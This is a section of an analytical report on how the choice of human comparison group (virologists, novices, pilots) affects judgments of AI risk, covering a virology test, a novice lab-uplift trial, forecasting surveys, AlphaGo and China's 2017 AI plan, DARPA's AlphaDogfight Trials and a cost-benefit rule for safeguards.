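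A later survey by the same institute provides a rough check on the 1.5% figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after the institute had announced that AI had passed the milestone. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were not the people who made the earlier forecasts, and some may not have heard about o3's result, but passing the milestone seems to have changed opinion much less than those forecasts implied.

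### How the virologists' scores became a baseline

The test has two human baselines, one from individuals and one from teams. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the research, explains that 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 multiple-choice questions, many of them based on problems from their own experiments. Experts then answered questions in their own sub-fields, excluding any they had written or reviewed. GPT-4o did better than 53% of them, and o3 scored at the 95th percentile.

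The experts scored low on this test, which required them to identify every correct answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which still uses this baseline to evaluate a new language model, gives their accuracy on the text-only questions as 21.1%. A score of 44% was enough for o3 to outperform nearly all of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the milestone in the risk survey used the best of five teams of virologists as its baseline. A sixth team drawn from the same population would have had a one-in-six chance of beating all five. The baseline is therefore demanding, but well below the best team that anyone could assemble.

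Neither baseline required anyone to carry out an experiment, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the test as a measure of knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading language models with some safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

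Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

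| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |

The actual percentages represent five people and four people, so the one-person difference is not meaningful. The virologists overestimated the novices most, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. But only 17 virologists answered, and the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

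The trial does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 76% reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the group with language models, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was also higher in the language-model group. An analysis designed after the trial combined the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

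The novices could use several models, including o3, which had matched the top team of virologists on a test. Experts wrote the test questions and included the relevant details in technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

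Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and much stronger models have appeared since. But the trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker by supplying a laboratory and materials and simplifying the DNA work.

The follow-up survey comes closest to measuring an effect on perceived risk. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial may not account for the whole change, because respondents had also seen one another's forecasts and three months had passed. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose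 to 0.7%.

### Do people react differently to different comparisons?

No published experiment appears to have told one group that an AI beats average adults, told another that the same AI beats experts, and then compared the two groups' levels of fear or their support for regulation. The closest experiments measure other outcomes or change a different part of the claim.

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, studied whose advice people follow. Online workers estimated quantities such as the length of a line, saw a suggestion, and could then revise their answer. The researchers generated every suggestion by adding or subtracting a small random number, so only the description of the adviser differed. In the third experiment, they measured how far workers moved from their first answer towards the suggestion.

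| Described as | Average movement towards the suggestion |
|---|---|
| A group of experienced experts | 69% |
| An AI that outscored most earlier participants | 61% |
| A randomly picked computer | 56% |
| An algorithm that combined several workers' answers | 51% |
| A randomly picked person | 44% |
| A fellow worker who outscored most earlier participants | 41% |

Changing the human comparison group affected the results more than changing the machine. A researcher who compared the AI only with the fellow worker would have concluded that people prefer advice from machines. Comparing the AI only with the experts would have given no clear answer, and comparing the combined algorithm with the experts would have suggested that people prefer advice from humans.

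This supports the idea that people's attitudes to AI depend on which humans it is compared with. But the participants were making trivial estimates, and following advice about a line's length is very different from supporting a law. Hou and Jung also excluded about two-thirds of the participants under rules set in advance, mostly for careless or unusable answers.

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) studied fear and policy in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*. They showed 311 Americans a video about a new generation of robots, featuring either a very humanlike robot or one that was clearly a machine. Some participants heard that the robots could outperform humans at tasks such as tennis and chess, and others heard only that the robots could do these tasks.

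With the humanlike robot, the claim that robots could outperform humans raised the perceived threat to jobs and safety from 4.33 to 4.88 on a seven-point scale and lowered support for robotics research from 5.94 to 5.12 on a ten-point scale. With the more machine-like robot, it had no significant effect on either measure. Such claims can therefore alarm people, but the effect depends on the robot they picture. Yogeeswaran and colleagues did not vary which humans the robots were said to outperform.

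In a laboratory experiment with 104 people and an online version with 589, Grundke found that people felt their status was threatened when a machine did job tasks better than humans. Contrary to expectations, those who felt more threatened were more willing to interact with the machine.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) asked people how an AI lie detector compares with the average human. Those who thought the average human was better made judgments further from the AI's. The correlation was only 0.29, and the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so general distrust of AI could explain both the beliefs and the disagreement with the AI.

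A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could truthfully tell half the participants that a real system is better than most of the public, and tell the other half that the same system is level with professionals. They would need about 400 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, less than two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. The plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese technology companies, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment", comparing it to the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

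Accounts from people who dealt with officials are better evidence for a causal link. In May 2017, before the plan came out, The New York Times reported that two professors who had advised the government on AI believed Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016 had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

But AI was already a policy priority in China. In July 2015, before AlphaGo had played any professional, the State Council made AI one of 11 priority areas in its "Internet Plus" policy. Government departments issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and the United States published its own AI research strategy that October, giving China another reason to act. The match against Ke also came too late to have prompted the national plan, which appeared within two months. AlphaGo probably made AI seem more urgent and helped its supporters in government, but there is little reason to think that a national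 plan depended on it.

The loser's status may have influenced the policy response. Few people credit Fan Hui's defeat with any effect on policy, although it was the first time a program had beaten a Go professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. But Fan lost in private, while huge audiences followed the match against Lee Sedol, so the effect of beating a champion can't be separated from the effect of doing it in public.

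### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the last of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Programs from eight teams fought one another in simulated F-16 fighter jets. The winner, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger.

The program faced only one human pilot, Banger, and the conditions favoured the program. The aircraft fought at close range with guns only. The program received exact information about its opponent's position, which real sensors may not provide. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and couldn't feel the forces that help a pilot judge an aircraft's movement. The program also made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training. Banger changed tactics and survived longer in the final round, which suggests five short fights gave him little time to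 adapt.

DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, emphasised the limits of the simulation. Three weeks later, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited the victory as proof that algorithms could outperform humans in virtual dogfights, and said a contest with full-sized aircraft would follow in 2024. He added that the military wanted AI to support human decision-makers, not replace them.

DARPA had announced Air Combat Evolution, the programme responsible for the real flights, in 2019, before the 5–0 result, and had designed the trials to prepare for it. The order of events is therefore weak evidence that the result led to the flights. The victory could still have helped the programme keep its funding and political support, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Banger had won.

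The result turned out to be a useful early sign despite its weaknesses. AI flew a modified F-16 in December 2022 and fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. DARPA did not say who won, so the dogfights do not show whether the program's advantage held outside the simulator.

### False alarms and late responses

A weak or unsuitable comparison pool can make AI seem more dangerous than it is. The laboratory trial is the best evidence for this, because the models that novices used had already done well against experts on written tests. AI Frontiers reports that even o1, an earlier model, scored about 87% on a test of knowledge relevant to weapons, compared with 60% for experts. Yet only four of the 77 novices finished the core tasks, far fewer than someone who took that lead as a measure of danger would have expected.

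Some risk assessments nevertheless use experts' scores as warning lines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats the expert baselines on several biology tests as "threshold levels for concern". On one test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 37.0%, just below the experts' 38.4%. The danger does not change at 38.4%, and testing a different group of experts would have produced a different threshold.

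False alarms can lead to safeguards that block students and scientists with legitimate questions, and people may take the next warning less seriously. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of earlier research, found that the studies available then were often speculative or limited in their methods. Heavy restrictions based on that evidence could have done real harm to research for little benefit.

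The opposite worry is that companies will demand proof that AI beats the very best people before treating it as dangerous. AI Frontiers argues that some companies' thresholds had become so high that real virologists who know enough to cause serious harm would fall below them. A threshold at the 95th percentile of experts would class 19 out of 20 experts as no concern. It also does not account for how many people an AI could help. Only a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programmes, whereas hundreds of millions use language models.

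Waiting is especially risky because safeguards take months to build. If AI goes from the level of a typical expert to the level of the best in about five months, as in the forecast for AI researchers, a company that starts work only when its model beats the best expert may have no safeguards ready for some time.

The experts' estimates give a rough way to weigh the two errors. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert thought that protections against misuse of the models, together with checks on customers and orders for synthetic DNA, would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the minimum in the survey, this would prevent an average of 850 deaths a year. If *p* is the probability that AI really has this ability and *C* is the yearly cost of the safeguards, expressed as an equivalent number of lives, they are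 worth having when

*p* > *C*/850

If the safeguards do as much harm as 85 deaths a year, a 10% chance that the danger is real would justify them. Waiting until the chance is 90% makes sense only if they do as much harm as 765 deaths a year. The survey's figures are opinions about a hypothetical situation, so the 850 could be far too high or too low. But the calculation supports taking precautions that do little harm, such as preparing filters, once a model matches ordinary experts on written tests. Restrictions that seriously hinder legitimate research need stronger evidence, preferably from a new laboratory trial with current models and more capable novices.
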